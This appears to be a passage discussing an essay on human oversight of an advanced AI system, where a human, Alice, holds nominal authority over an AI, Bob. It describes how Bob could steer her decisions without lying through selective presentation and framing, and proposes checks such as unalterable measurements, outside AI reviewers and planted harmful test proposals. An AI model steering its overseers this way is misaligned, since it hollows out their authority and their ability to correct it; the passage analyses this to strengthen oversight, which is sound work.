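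According to the essay, Alice needs to know only how the work affects things she already cares about and can recognise. When the effects are hard to judge, Alice and Bob have to break the problem into parts she can assess. AI systems from another company also review Bob's plans and question him about his intentions.

The essay assumes that people have already solved the main technical problems, so Bob is honestly trying to help. But it concedes several points that would matter if he weren't. Charlie, a human liaison officer, talks to Bob every day but would need other AI systems to catch him in a deliberate deception. AI systems control most of the information people receive. Things would go well for a long time even if Alice stopped paying attention, though the essay warns that the system would eventually fail if everyone did.

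Her authority could therefore become nominal, like that of a constitutional monarch who signs laws that others have decided on. Bob chooses what to show her, builds the models that answer her questions and helps frame her options. If he wanted a particular decision, he could probably get it without telling her anything false.

But people often have real authority over work they can't follow. A patient who doesn't understand knee surgery can refuse it, ask another surgeon and notice afterwards whether the knee still hurts, and the surgeon controls none of these. Alice's authority is real to the extent that she can do similar things, such as check measurements that Bob can't alter and stop a project even if he disagrees. The reviewers from another company also help, but less if they share Bob's blind spots, as similar Go programs can.

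Alice's company could also test her judgement by secretly giving her some proposals that its staff know to be harmful, with demonstrations as polished as Bob's usual ones. If she approves these as often as the rest, her review isn't protecting anyone from harmful proposals.
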